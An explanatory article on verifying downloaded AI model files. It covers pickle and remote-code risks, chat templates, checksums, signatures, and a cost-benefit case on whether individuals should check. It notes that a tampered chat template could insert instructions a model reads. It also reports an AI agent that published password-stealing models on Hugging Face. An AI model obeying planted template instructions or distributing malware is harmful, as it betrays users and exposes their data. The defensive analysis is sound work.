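# Can users be expected to verify AI model files? Trust in downloaded software and AI security

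## What a model file contains and what it means to verify one

A trained AI model is a set of files, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computer. Many companies and hobbyists publish such files for free on hubs, websites where anyone can post or download models. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,107,935 model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest hub. A model file mainly contains the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. To use them, a person opens the file in a runtime, the program that reads it and runs the model.

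A file from a stranger may not match its label, so the obvious advice is to verify it before opening it. Verification is harder to define for a model than for most downloads, because a model download has several parts, some of them closer to programs than to data, and a file that passes one kind of check can fail another.

### From click to first reply

A teacher who wants a chatbot that works offline on her laptop might install LM Studio, a desktop program that runs language models using llama.cpp, an open-source runtime. Hugging Face's *GGUF usage with LM Studio* describes how she can then download a model. Once she enables LM Studio in her Hugging Face settings, it appears in the "Use this model" menu on the page of any suitable model, and selecting it starts the download. She can also search within LM Studio or paste in the address of a model's page.

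Her one decision is which size of the model to download. There are usually several because publishers quantize models, which means storing each weight less precisely to make the file smaller, with some loss of quality. LM Studio's *Download an LLM* recommends a 4-bit version or better if the machine can run it. Once the download finishes, she selects the model from a list and watches a progress bar while the loader, the part of the runtime that reads the file into memory, runs. Then she types a greeting and gets a reply. Neither guide includes a step for checking the file. This is default trust, meaning that a download opens and runs unless someone acts to stop it.

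Her download was a single file in GGUF, a format for running language models on personal computers. Hugging Face's *GGUF* describes the format as storing metadata and tensors (arrays of numbers) in one file. The tensors are the model's weights. The metadata covers most of the rest of what the runtime needs, such as settings that describe the model's shape and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the numbered fragments (tokens) that the model processes.

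The metadata also contains a chat template. A conversational model learns from text in a fixed layout that marks where each speaker begins and ends, and it works properly only if new text has the same layout. The chat template is a small script that turns the conversation into that text. It is written in Jinja, which, as NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* explains, is a real programming language with loops, conditions and variables. The template for Google's Gemma 4 is about 250 lines long, and the runtime executes it again each time someone adds a message. According to LM Studio's *Prompt Template*, the program takes the template from the model file by default, so the user doesn't have to do anything. The teacher's laptop has therefore run a short program from the download before she sees her first reply. The template only produces text, but that text is everything the model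 reads, so a tampered template could add instructions of its own.

After the runtime applies the template, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The runtime picks one, using settings that a GGUF file can also contain, and repeats this until the model produces a token that means "stop".

Other models come as a folder of files. NobodyWho contrasts GGUF with the usual safetensors repository, which keeps the settings, tokenizer and template in separate files beside the weights. Safetensors is a format that stores only arrays of numbers and a description of them. Publishers of very large models also split the weights across several files and add an index that maps each array to its file. Even with GGUF, a model that accepts images normally needs a second file, often about a gigabyte in size, to process them.

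Developers tend to work with folders of this kind, which they load with Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library. Hugging Face's *Loading models* shows that a single line of code can download and open a model. The library reads the settings, builds an empty model of the right shape from code it already contains, and fills in the weights. This works as long as the library has code for the model's design. When researchers invent a new design, such as a new way of representing word order, the weights are useless without code that specifies how to apply them. The researchers therefore put that code in the repository as Python files, because, as Siddiq and colleagues point out, every user would otherwise have to write it afresh. Developers who want the model then set the option trust_remote_code to "True".

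With the option on, Python files from the repository run on the developer's machine when the model loads. They have the same powers as any other program the developer starts, including reading documents and using the network. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74 percent. They counted repositories that had the tag for custom code or contained files with certain names, so the figure measures how often such code is present, not how many people run it. The share is small but includes famous models, such as the paper's example, DeepSeek-R1. On two small hubs, PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab, every model in the study came with code. Even with the option off, a repository's code could run because of flaws that Red Hat (2026) recorded in one version of Transformers and Rapid7 recorded in older versions of Diffusers, a library for diffusion models.

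### Data and program

All of this depends on the distinction between data and programs, which people use every day without naming it. A photograph is data, so the viewing program controls what happens when someone opens it, and the file only supplies the colours. An installer is a program, so whoever wrote it decides what happens, and most people are at least a little warier of opening one.

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, divide model formats into data-based formats, which describe a model, and code-based formats, which save the Python objects that make it up. They also distinguish self-contained files, which let a library rebuild the whole model, from files that hold only weights. A weights-only file contains nothing to run, but its user still has to get the code for the model's design from somewhere. If that source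 is unreliable, the user still risks running malicious code.

The code-based format that matters most is pickle, Python's own way of saving objects and for years the standard container for weights in PyTorch, the popular machine-learning framework. A pickle file contains a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, although people speak of "loading" it as if it were only data. *Never a dill moment*, a 2021 article from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes the small interpreter inside Python that carries out these instructions one after another. The interpreter uses a stack, a pile of values that each instruction can add to or take from. To rebuild a short list of numbers, the instructions make an empty list, put the numbers on the stack, move them into the list, and stop. The value on top of the stack at the end is the result.

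Pickle's interpreter has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, and using it to build a list is harmless. The risk comes from how it loads more complicated objects. A saved model consists of objects defined in a library such as PyTorch, and pickle doesn't copy those definitions into the file. It stores only the name of each function or class and the name of the module that contains it. When the file is loaded, one instruction makes Python import the module and look up the name. Another makes Python call what it found, with arguments taken from the pile. In a legitimate file, the name belongs to something like a function that rebuilds an array of numbers.

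By default, Python's loading routine imports any function or class that a pickle file names, according to the official documentation for *pickle*. Every Python installation includes functions that start other programs or run text as Python code. If a file names one of these functions and supplies a command, the computer runs the command while opening the file, before the model has loaded. Trail of Bits notes that importing a module can be enough, because Python runs a module's code when it imports it. The file's remaining instructions can then rebuild a working model. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates this with a harmless example, in which the inserted code prints a message and the original data then loads normally.

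The Python documentation tells readers to unpickle only data they trust. It contrasts pickle with JSON, a plain text format for names and values, where reading an untrusted file does not by itself allow the file to run code. But Digregorio and colleagues examined two model formats that use JSON and found that the libraries reading them could still treat parts of the text as names of functions to fetch and call, much as happens with a pickle. Whether a model file is only data therefore depends on its loader as well as the file, and someone who checks only the format can get this wrong.

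### Four meanings of "verify"

A person who says "I verified the model" could mean any of four things.

Verifying a model file may mean checking its integrity, or whether it has exactly the bytes its publisher released. The usual tool is a checksum, a short string computed from the file that changes if the file does. The publisher posts the string, the user computes it again from the download, and the two should match. Hugging Face's command-line tool can do this comparison for files already on the disk, according to a guide by the AI developer Nous Research. The comparison detects damage in transit. It also detects one of the attacks that Siddiq and colleagues describe, in which someone swaps a file on its way to the user or in the folder where the user's computer stores downloaded copies.

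A checksum does not catch another of their attacks, the malicious fork. The attacker copies a harmless model, changes the code that comes with it, and uploads the result from a different account as an improved version. Suppose the account's name differs by one letter from the original maker's. A user who downloads the wrong model gets exactly the file the attacker uploaded, so its checksum matches the one on the page. The file has integrity but lacks authenticity, because it does not come from the person or organisation it appears to come from.

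The standard tool for authenticity is a digital signature, which shows cryptographically that the holder of a given key approved a given file. Because a model may consist of many files, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends signing a single list of all their checksums. The user's software checks the signature on the list, then recomputes every checksum, and verification fails if any of them doesn't match. The software also needs the expected signer's identity. In the model-signing tool that Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* introduces, the user types this identity as part of the command. A user who mistakes an imitator's name for the real maker's because they differ by only one letter will type the imitator's name, and the check will succeed.

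Authenticity does not establish load safety, the property that opening a file cannot make the computer run the author's instructions. An author can put a harmful command in a pickle file and sign it, and the signature will be valid. Hugging Face says that signed uploads to its hub establish where a file came from but do not guarantee that it is safe. If a thief takes over a trusted maintainer's account, a user who checks only the account name will notice nothing wrong. Checking for a signature made with a key that the thief doesn't have would expose the takeover.

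Behavioural safety means that the model, once running, does what its user expects and hides no harmful behaviour. Somebody could further train a model to steer every question about savings towards one company's products, then save it as plain arrays of numbers. A sound loader can open this safely because the file contains no code to run. Conversely, a pickle file may contain the genuine model, which answers every question well, along with an added command that copies the user's passwords when the file is loaded.

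Integrity, authenticity and load safety are at least yes-or-no matters, but there is no reference string to compare a model's behaviour with. The Coalition for Secure AI concedes that a signature alone does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. A signature can still bind a claim to a name. If a tester signs a statement that a model reached a certain score on a certain benchmark, nobody can alter the statement unnoticed, which helps hold the tester to account later. The claim is still only as reliable as the tester, and the benchmark covers only the questions in it.

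Quantization makes verification even harder for people like the teacher. Hugging Face's guide demonstrates a download with a version of Ministral 3, a model made by the French company Mistral, but the file comes from an account named lmstudio-community. Converting a model to GGUF and compressing it produces a different file, so a checksum of Mistral's original weights could not match, even if the model behaves just as Mistral intended. The Coalition proposes that whoever converts a model sign the new version, which extends the record back to the original but requires the user to trust the converter as well as the original developer.

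### Three kinds of user

Digregorio and colleagues conclude that most frameworks and hubs handle these risks partially at best, often by shifting responsibility "to the user". They mean a user who writes the line of code that loads a model. The teacher with LM Studio and a bank are also users, but all three are in different positions.

The teacher could in principle choose an account whose name she recognises. If the page shows a checksum, she can compute her own and compare the two, but a match mostly shows that the download arrived whole, since anyone able to replace the file might also replace the checksum on the same page. She can stick to GGUF and avoid pickle. She never encounters the trust_remote_code option, because it belongs to the Python libraries. She can read the chat template in LM Studio, but she will understand little of its 250 lines of Jinja, and nobody can interpret the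 weights' billions of numbers just by looking at them. She can check the model's behaviour by trying it out and seeing whether its answers seem sensible.

A developer has more options. Transformers already picks safetensors over pickle where a repository offers both, and the developer can refuse a model that comes only as a pickle. They can also leave trust_remote_code off, or read the Python files before turning it on. Reading the files is less work than it sounds, at least for a single model. Siddiq and colleagues collected 128,487 Python files from some 46,000 repositories, fewer than three per repository on average, and only about half of the files could run during loading. A repository can change after the developer has read it, so Hugging Face advises loading custom models from a fixed revision, a particular dated state of the repository. The developer can also check signatures and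 checksums. These choices rarely affect only the developer, because people who use the finished application inherit them, usually without knowing there was a choice.

An organisation with security staff can turn such choices into rules that software enforces, so users don't have to remember them. The Coalition for Secure AI describes a deployment policy that accepts signatures only from certain identities, bans pickle, and rejects models trained on data the organisation doesn't trust. Software enforces the policy right after the download and ideally again just before loading, in case someone altered the files in between. The cloud provider Exoscale applies a similar rule to its customers. Its *Trusted model providers* explains that the service runs a repository's own code only if the model comes from a provider on a reviewed list.

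An organisation can also test a model on its own work before anyone relies on it, and it can confine the model by limiting the files, networks and tools it can reach. Testing is the best available check on behaviour, but it is incomplete. The Coalition warns that failures in AI systems are often subtle and may appear only over several interactions. A bank that runs a thousand test questions may find a fault that the teacher would have missed, but even if it finds none, it won't know how the model will answer questions outside the test.

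## The view that whoever downloads a model should check it

Much of the published advice on model files leaves the checking to whoever downloads them. Hugging Face scans uploads for suspicious content, but it warns that the scanner can miss things and that it is "your responsibility as a user to check if something is safe". There are better reasons for this view than a company's self-protection, and some of the people who hold it have no commercial interest in it.

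The downloader is the only person who knows what the file is for. The same model may write poems on a spare laptop or summarise patients' records in a hospital, and its publisher can't tell which. A check that would waste time on the laptop may be essential in the hospital. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's cybersecurity agency, therefore leaves each organisation to assess its own risks and choose its precautions.

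The most thorough defence of checking files oneself comes from outside AI. The developers of Qubes OS, an operating system for people with unusually strong security needs, want users to verify every file they download, including Qubes itself. Qubes OS's *Verifying signatures* explains that an attacker could tamper with a file through any of the web servers, hosting staff, internet providers or Wi-Fi networks between its author and its user. A user who checks the author's signature has to trust only the author. The developers call this "distrusting the infrastructure" and include their own website, which they predict "will surely be compromised one day".

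Hobbyists' work reaches the public only through open publishing, but this also means that there may be nobody except the user to check a model. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises a site that shares models through magnet links, which let users download a file in pieces from one another's computers. Its operators promise that nobody can take the models down. No company vets the files, but each link contains a checksum, so users can accept pieces from strangers and still know that they add up to the file the link describes.

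Checking also costs little, because Windows, macOS and Linux all come with a command that computes checksums, and the main tool for checking model signatures is free. One person who checks can also protect many others. In November 2019, attackers put a coin-stealing program on the official website of the cryptocurrency Monero. According to Trend Micro's *Official Monero Website Compromised, Delivers Coin Stealer Malware*, within about a day of the break-in a user noticed that a download's checksum didn't match the one on the site and posted a warning.

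### Who gets the advice

The official guidance is for institutions. The Australian Signals Directorate, with agencies from seven other countries including Britain and the United States, published recommendations for large organisations and governments, and updated them in March 2026. They include using "checksums, hashes and digital signatures" to check a model's integrity and keeping a register of the model versions that staff have verified and tested. The US National Security Agency and several partners gave similar advice about training data in May 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) summarises that advice as using checksums to detect altered data and digital signatures to authenticate revisions. The NSA aimed its advice especially at system owners and administrators in defence.

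Developers get blunter instructions. In *The AI Odyssey*, a 2026 talk, Red Hat engineer Sharma tells them to "verify signatures before loading any model." In *SECURITY.md*, llama.cpp's developers advise people who can't isolate their models, or who have to expose them to an untrusted network, to confirm that the hash (checksum) of any download "matches a known-good value", but don't say where to find one.

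In *Verify model files and code*, a lesson in an online course about running models locally, Copes suggests that individuals check who runs the repository, which model a file derives from, which revision it is, and its hashes "when available". The teacher with LM Studio is unlikely to come across any of this. Even Hugging Face's sentence about her responsibility is on a page about pickle, a format she doesn't use.

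### Comparing checksums

Suppose a developer downloads a model from a small laboratory's website, which shows a checksum beside the link. The usual kind is SHA-256, a function that reads every byte of the file and produces 256 bits, which programs display as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different checksum, and nobody has published a practical way to build a second file with the same checksum. An older function, MD5, no longer offers that assurance, because researchers can construct pairs of different files that share a checksum.

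The developer runs the command, waits while the computer reads several gigabytes, and compares the result with the string on the page. If a single character differs, the file isn't the one the checksum describes. The connection may have dropped, or somebody may have changed the file, but the comparison doesn't show which.

If an attacker breaks into the laboratory's website, they can add a harmful command to the model, then replace both the file and the checksum on the page. A developer who downloads the tampered file will find that its checksum matches the published one, but the match shows only that the attacker's file arrived undamaged. Some hubs compute the checksum themselves from whatever an account uploads, so an attacker who takes over the account doesn't even have to edit the page.

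A similar attack hit Linux Mint, a popular free operating system, in February 2016. Attackers broke into the project's website and pointed its download links at a version containing malware. gHacks' *Linux Mint hacked, ISO images compromised* reports that they also changed the checksum on the site so that the infected files would pass the check. Lee points out in *Backdoored Linux Mint, and the Perils of Checksums* that a stronger checksum function would not have helped. At Monero, comparing checksums worked because the listed checksum was still genuine.

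A checksum is therefore only as trustworthy as the route by which it reaches the user. Copes recommends recording the hash of a version one has tested. That would show if the file was later swapped, but it wouldn't help if the file was bad from the start.

### Checking a signature

If a laboratory digitally signs its files, an attacker needs more than control of the website to pass off a tampered one. The publisher has two mathematically linked keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that it hands out. Only the private key can create a signature for a given piece of data, which anyone with the public key can then confirm. An attacker can copy the laboratory's old signature but can't make a new one in the laboratory's name for the tampered file.

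OpenSSF Model Signing is the main standard for signing AI models, published in June 2025 by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature over the kind of checksum list that the Coalition for Secure AI recommends. The list can cover the weights, settings, tokenizer and anything else in the model's folder. If someone changes even one byte of the chat template, its checksum no longer matches the list, and editing the list to match breaks the signature. The signature sits in a small separate file, so publishers don't have to repackage the model.

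The user still needs the right public key, and Qubes OS's developers warn that anybody can generate a key in someone else's name. The standard accepts ordinary keys and company certificates, but its developers recommend Sigstore, a free service that ties a signature to a login instead. When publishers run the signing command, they log in through a browser window, for example with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. Sigstore then certifies that the holder of a given key controls that account. The certificate is valid only long enough to sign one model, so the publisher has no long-lived key to guard. Sigstore also records the signature and certificate in a public log from which nobody can delete entries. A company that watches the log can notice if somebody else signs a model in its name.

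IBM's *Signature verification* describes how to check the company's Granite models. The user installs the tool, downloads the complete model with its signature file, and types a command that includes the email address IBM signs with and the address of IBM's login service. The tool confirms that the certificate names both addresses, that the log contains the signature, and that the signature matches the signed list, then compares the files with that list. The user has to supply the signer's identity because the tool has no way to determine whom the user means to trust. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), signing works with default settings, but verification has "no sensible defaults".

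If the laboratory signs its models and the developer already knows its signing address, checking the signature can expose the attack on the laboratory's website. If the attacker leaves the old signature in place, the check fails because the tampered file doesn't match the list. If the attacker signs the file from another account, the check fails because the signature, though valid, names the wrong signer. The attacker could instead delete the signature and hope that the developer accepts an unsigned model, since many publishers don't sign. Or the attacker could rewrite the instructions on the page to give the attacker's own address. A developer who has never checked the laboratory's models before will copy that address, and the check will succeed.

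Signatures work best for people who learned the publisher's identity earlier or from another source. Linux Mint's developers had signed a list of their checksums in 2016, but Lee found nothing on the download page about the signature or how to check it.

### Who signs and which tools check

Some large companies sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA uses its own certificate and instructs users to download it from the catalogue's server. Anyone who took over that server could in principle replace the model, signature and certificate together, although a user who had kept the certificate from an earlier visit would notice.

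In OpenSSF's July podcast *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the group's work on AI, described other progress. Kaggle, a hub owned by Google, signs models as people upload them and verifies the signatures on its own servers. IBM signs its Granite models but still calls the feature experimental and offers it to "security-conscious users".

The main tool for people who download models is the command-line program that IBM and NVIDIA both recommend. Organisations that run their models with Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, can install an add-on that verifies a model's signature before the program that uses it starts. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes this add-on, but notes that enforcement at the point of download otherwise "remains manual". Red Hat's *Release Notes* list signing and verifying AI models as a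 preview feature of the company's signing product.

Software for personal computers is further behind. In July, Maruseac said that PyTorch might in future check signatures before it loads a model. He also said that volunteers could add the check to Ollama, a popular runtime that downloads models by itself. Until somebody does, Ollama's users have to run the check themselves.

### What a valid signature leaves open

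Anyone with a free Google account can sign a model. If the user has never heard of the signer, a valid signature shows only that whoever controls the account approved these files, and the account may be a day old. In November 2026 the security firm JFrog found a new Hugging Face account, run by an AI agent, that had published a password-stealing program as a version of Llama. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the account returned under a new name five hours later with a second malicious model. Its operator could have put valid signatures on both. A stranger's signature still has a modest use, because it lets the user check that a later update came from the same signer.

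A familiar signer's name offers more assurance, but less than Sharma's slogan "Signed = Trusted" implies. The Australian Signals Directorate cautions that checksums and signatures only compare a file with its source, so they can't reveal anything that happened before publication. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training runs. If a company signed a model damaged this way without noticing, the signature would still be valid. Qubes OS's developers say cryptography can't settle whom to trust, and they call that choice "more of a social and political decision".

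A signature also covers only what the publisher signs. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) presents an attack through the templates and settings that accompany a model. The attack works when publishers sign only the weights, which the paper describes as common practice, but fails if they sign the whole bundle and the user verifies all of it. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that Sigstore's log records who signed a file but not which site distributed it. A signature also doesn't show that a model is current, so a website could serve an old version that the publisher has withdrawn and the check would still pass.

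For people like the teacher, the largest gap comes from conversion. Google (2025) introduced the signing tool to confirm that an application uses "exactly the model that was created by the developers". The teacher's converted file is not that model. Whoever converted it can sign it, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a dishonest converter can sign a tampered file just as validly as an honest one. The signature shows who did the conversion. To check that they did it faithfully, somebody has to repeat the conversion from the original weights and compare the bytes.

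Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and found that none recorded enough information for an outsider to rebuild the model files exactly, partly because the format has no place to record how the conversion software was built. The problem looks fixable. When they took four repositories that disclosed more than most and supplied two missing details (how precisely to store each array of weights, and a compiler setting that affects how the program rounds numbers), they could rebuild seven of eight files exactly. Even an exact rebuild would show only that whoever converted the model was honest, because any harmful behaviour hidden in the original weights would also be in the rebuilt file.

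The table sets out how much each successful check shows about the four properties that people may mean by "verified".

| Successful check | Integrity | Authenticity | Load safety | Behavioural safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum matches the one on the download page | Yes, unless someone replaced both | No | No | No |
| Checksum matches one that the publisher supplied by a separate, trusted route | Yes | Yes | Only as far as the user trusts the publisher | Only as far as the user trusts the publisher |
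| Valid signature from a publisher whose identity the user already knew | Yes, for every file on the signed list | Yes | Only as far as the user trusts the publisher | Only as far as the user trusts the publisher |
| Valid signature from a known converter | Yes, for the converted file | Yes for the converter, no for the original developer | Only as far as the user trusts the converter | Only as far as the user trusts both the converter and the original developer |
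| Valid signature from an unknown account | Yes, for the files that account signed | Only that this account signed them | No | No |

### Reading the result

A case from ordinary software shows how much a signature check depends on the person doing it. Paganini (2026), in *Official JDownloader site served malware to Windows and Linux users*, reports that attackers altered links on the website of JDownloader, a download manager, on 6 and 7 May. Its maker, AppWork GmbH, always signs its installers. According to Hackread's *Hackers Hijack JDownloader Site to Deliver Malware Through Installers*, the malicious Windows files either had no signature or showed names such as Zipline LLC and The Water Team. Visitors who looked at the signature could have avoided the malware, provided they knew to expect AppWork, a name that doesn't resemble JDownloader. People who updated from inside the program didn't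 need to know this, because the program verifies its own updates.

Checking model signatures takes similar judgement. IBM's instructions tell users to check that the large weight files have downloaded fully and that nobody has added, removed or changed a file in the folder. A failed check may therefore mean an attack or an incomplete download. The same page gives IBM's signing address with capital letters in one place and without them in another, which could confuse users who have to spot a slightly wrong address. Sharma's slides shorten the verification command and leave out the signer's identity, which the tool's documentation includes in every Sigstore check.

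Relying on downloaders can work only if they run these checks before opening the file. They also have to know which signer to expect, treat a missing signature as a warning, and remember that a valid one doesn't mean the model is safe.

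## The view that users are right not to check

Checking a file takes time, and if the file turns out to be fine, the user gains nothing from the check. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that ignoring security advice is often rational, whereas experts usually blamed it on lazy users or badly designed tools. He reasoned that everyone who follows the advice spends effort, but only the few who would otherwise have become victims benefit.

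Herley put this as a simple rule. Suppose that a fraction *p* of users fall victim to an attack each year, and that each victim suffers harm *H*. Advice that lowers the fraction by Δ*p* saves the average user Δ*p* × *H*, so it is worth following only if the burden on the average user is smaller than that. He complained that people who write advice ask only whether it lowers the risk at all, which almost any advice does, and treat the user's time as if it had no value.

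### Herley's calculation

Herley's main example is phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into giving away their passwords. Experts told users to read web addresses closely to spot fakes such as "paypa1.com", which replaces the last letter of "paypal" with a digit. Herley used an estimate that phishing catches 0.37 percent of users a year and assumed that each victim spends 10 hours recovering. Averaged over all users, that is 0.0037 × 600 minutes, or 2.22 minutes each per year. Reading addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year. Even if it stopped phishing completely, following the advice would take 164 times as much of users' time as phishing does.

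Herley converted this time into money by valuing an hour at $14.50, twice the US minimum wage, and counting 180 million American adults online. On those figures, victims' clean-up time cost $96 million a year, and following the advice would have cost $15.9 billion a year. He counted the stolen money separately, at about $60 million a year, or 33 cents per user, and banks refunded most of it.

False alarms make checking even less worthwhile. Herley found no evidence that browser warnings about website certificates, which are meant to prove a site's identity, had ever saved anyone from harm. Scanners for model files also raise false alarms. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) ran four scanners on a sample of 10,000 models. Together, the scanners flagged 565 models, of which only eight were malicious.

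Herley also suggested that users understand the risks better than experts do, which is harder to defend. In *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) tested how well people make such choices. They gave participants online accounts holding up to $5 of real money, told them the exact chance that a simulated hacker would empty the account, and offered them a safer but slower login. In the first round, 48 percent of participants made the choice with the better expected return, and in the second 58 percent did. At the lowest risk, the safer login was never worth the time, but only a third turned it down in the first round. At the highest risk, it was always worth the time, and 63 percent took it. People responded to the risk but made mistakes in both directions, even though they knew the odds. People who download a model don't know the odds, so if they are right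 to skip the check, it may be by luck.

### The same calculation for a model file

Suppose the teacher with LM Studio needs five minutes to check a model, and her check always detects a malicious one. At Herley's $14.50 an hour, each check costs her $1.21. Suppose also that a malicious file would cost her $5,000 in stolen money and lost time. The $5,000 is a guess, and readers can substitute their own figure.

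The remaining number is the chance that the file is malicious. Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious models (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). If the teacher picked a repository at random, her chance of getting one of them would be about 1 in 655,000. At $5,000 per malicious file, her average loss would be about three-quarters of a cent, so the check costs nearly 160 times what it saves. Checking would be worthwhile only if it took less than two seconds, or if a malicious file would cost her more than about $790,000.

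But she uses GGUF files, and all five malicious models were of that type. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only 226,310 of the repositories held such files. That raises her chance of picking a malicious one to about 1 in 45,000 and her average loss to 11 cents. The check still costs 11 times as much as that loss.

Checking looks worthwhile, however, for someone who seeks out obscure "uncensored" models, which other people have altered to stop refusing requests. According to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), all five malicious repositories advertised such models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" in July. Five in 6,500 is 1 in 1,300, which gives an average loss of $3.85, about three times the cost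 of the check. There were probably more such models by November, but the check would still be worth its cost if there were fewer than about 20,000.

This result generously assumes that the check works and that everyone who downloads a malicious model suffers the loss. Comparing checksums would not have helped with these five models, because the attackers uploaded the files themselves. Looking at the uploader's account might have helped with two of them. KIberblick notes that the account was new and had also created 12 empty repositories named after models people were expecting. For the loss to occur, the user or an AI agent also had to run a command, not just open the file. If only one downloader in ten did so, the average loss would fall to 38 cents and the check would cost more than it saved.

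### What one scan counts

Düzgün looked only for instructions hidden in chat templates and extra data after the weights. Neither check would reveal a harmful command in a pickle file or a model trained to give dishonest advice, so the figure of five is a minimum.

Researchers who looked for other things found much higher rates. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, loaded 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from repositories last updated in 2025 and watched what each did to the computer. They confirmed 23 as malicious. Ali and Case built a similar tool, ModelShield, which also runs the model after loading it. They scanned 329,164 models on Hugging Face between March and August 2026 and found 146 malicious ones, but describe only four of these as real-world malware.

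For each count, the table shows the average loss for someone choosing at random from that group, again assuming each loss is $5,000. Checking is worthwhile where that average is above $1.21.

| Models counted | Malicious | Chance | Average loss without a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All public repositories | 5 of 3,273,389 | 1 in 655,000 | 0.8 cents |
| Models in ModelShield's scans, counting only real-world malware | 4 of 329,164 | 1 in 82,000 | 6 cents |
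| Repositories with GGUF files | 5 of 226,310 | 1 in 45,000 | 11 cents |
| PyTorch and Keras files from 2025 | 23 of 77,974 | 1 in 3,400 | $1.47 |
| Models in ModelShield's scans, counting everything malicious | 146 of 329,164 | 1 in 2,300 | $2.22 |
| "Uncensored" models | 5 of about 6,500 | 1 in 1,300 | $3.85 |

The numbers are far larger under a broader definition. The security company Protect AI has scanned more than four million models for Hugging Face and found "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them (The Next Web, 2026), or more than one in a hundred. But a suspicious file is not necessarily an attack, so it would be wrong to assign a $5,000 loss to each one.

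The rows that count only real attacks matter most for the teacher, and they support Herley's argument. The fifth row includes many files that probably would have cost her far less than $5,000. A developer who loads pickle files from strangers has less reason to feel reassured, because opening such a file can run an attacker's command.

### Downloads and removals

If most people download well-known models from well-known companies, the risk per download is lower than the table suggests. But a malicious model can become popular. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) described a fake copy of an OpenAI release that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. Somebody had probably inflated the count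 to make the model look trustworthy. Even if only one download in 50 was genuine, this repository had about twice the 2,428 downloads that Düzgün counted for all five of his repositories.

None of these scans measured the share of all downloads that are malicious, which would be the right figure to use. Nobody knows how many computers the five models infected either, because one person can download a file several times and never run it.

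Düzgün's count also covers only one day. It didn't include the fake OpenAI model because Hugging Face had removed that model months before. Hugging Face disabled the five models he counted within three days of the scan, so a scan a week later would have missed them too. People who download new models early face a higher risk than a one-day count suggests. Ali and Case found one malicious model within an hour of its upload, when it already showed 126 downloads. Another stayed up for three days without any of the platform's scanners detecting it.

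None of this refutes Herley's argument about the individual user. If Hugging Face and outside researchers keep the rate low, the teacher gains little by repeating their work. But her choice not to check is rational only because they do that work. If everybody stopped checking, attackers would have more time before anyone noticed them, and the rate would rise.

### Rare but very large losses

Assuming a single loss of $5,000 ignores how widely victims' losses could vary. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the program hidden in two of the five models could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, capture webcam images and target cryptocurrency wallets. One victim might spend an afternoon recovering, while another might lose their savings. Herley could point to American banks that refunded stolen money, but a cryptocurrency wallet has no bank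 to refund its owner.

Herley argued that advisers quote worst cases, while users experience average losses. A proper average already includes the worst cases. If one victim in a hundred lost $500,000, that would add $5,000 to the average loss and double the value of checking. The check would then save the teacher about 1.5 cents, or 22 cents if she counts only GGUF files, but it would still cost her $1.21.

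People reasonably pay more than their expected loss to avoid ruin, which is why they buy insurance, but few would buy a policy that cost 11 times the expected claim, let alone 160 times. The argument for checking is much stronger for a hospital. If a malicious model could expose patients' records and cost the hospital several million dollars, a five-minute check is worthwhile even at the lowest rate in the table. This is a good reason for official guidance to address institutions first.

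### Losses to other people

The teacher's calculation also leaves out harm to other people. Malware on her laptop might expose her pupils' data or attack other computers on the school's network, harming people who never chose to take the risk. Herley's own paper shows how large such losses can be. He cites a campaign of 350 million spam messages that produced $2,731 in sales. If one message in a hundred reached an inbox and wasted two seconds, the campaign wasted about $28,000 worth of the recipients' time. Like the spammer, someone who skips a check has little reason to care about losses that fall on others.

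A developer can pass a bad model on to many more people. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 models that Protect AI had flagged as unsafe. They found 419 other models derived from these, 185 connected software packages, and more than 1,200 public applications whose code referred to the flagged models. One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, had 655,000 downloads and appeared in 82 applications. The people using those applications had no file to check and probably didn't know which model was inside. Not all flagged models are malicious, so these numbers indicate how far an attack could spread rather than actual damage.

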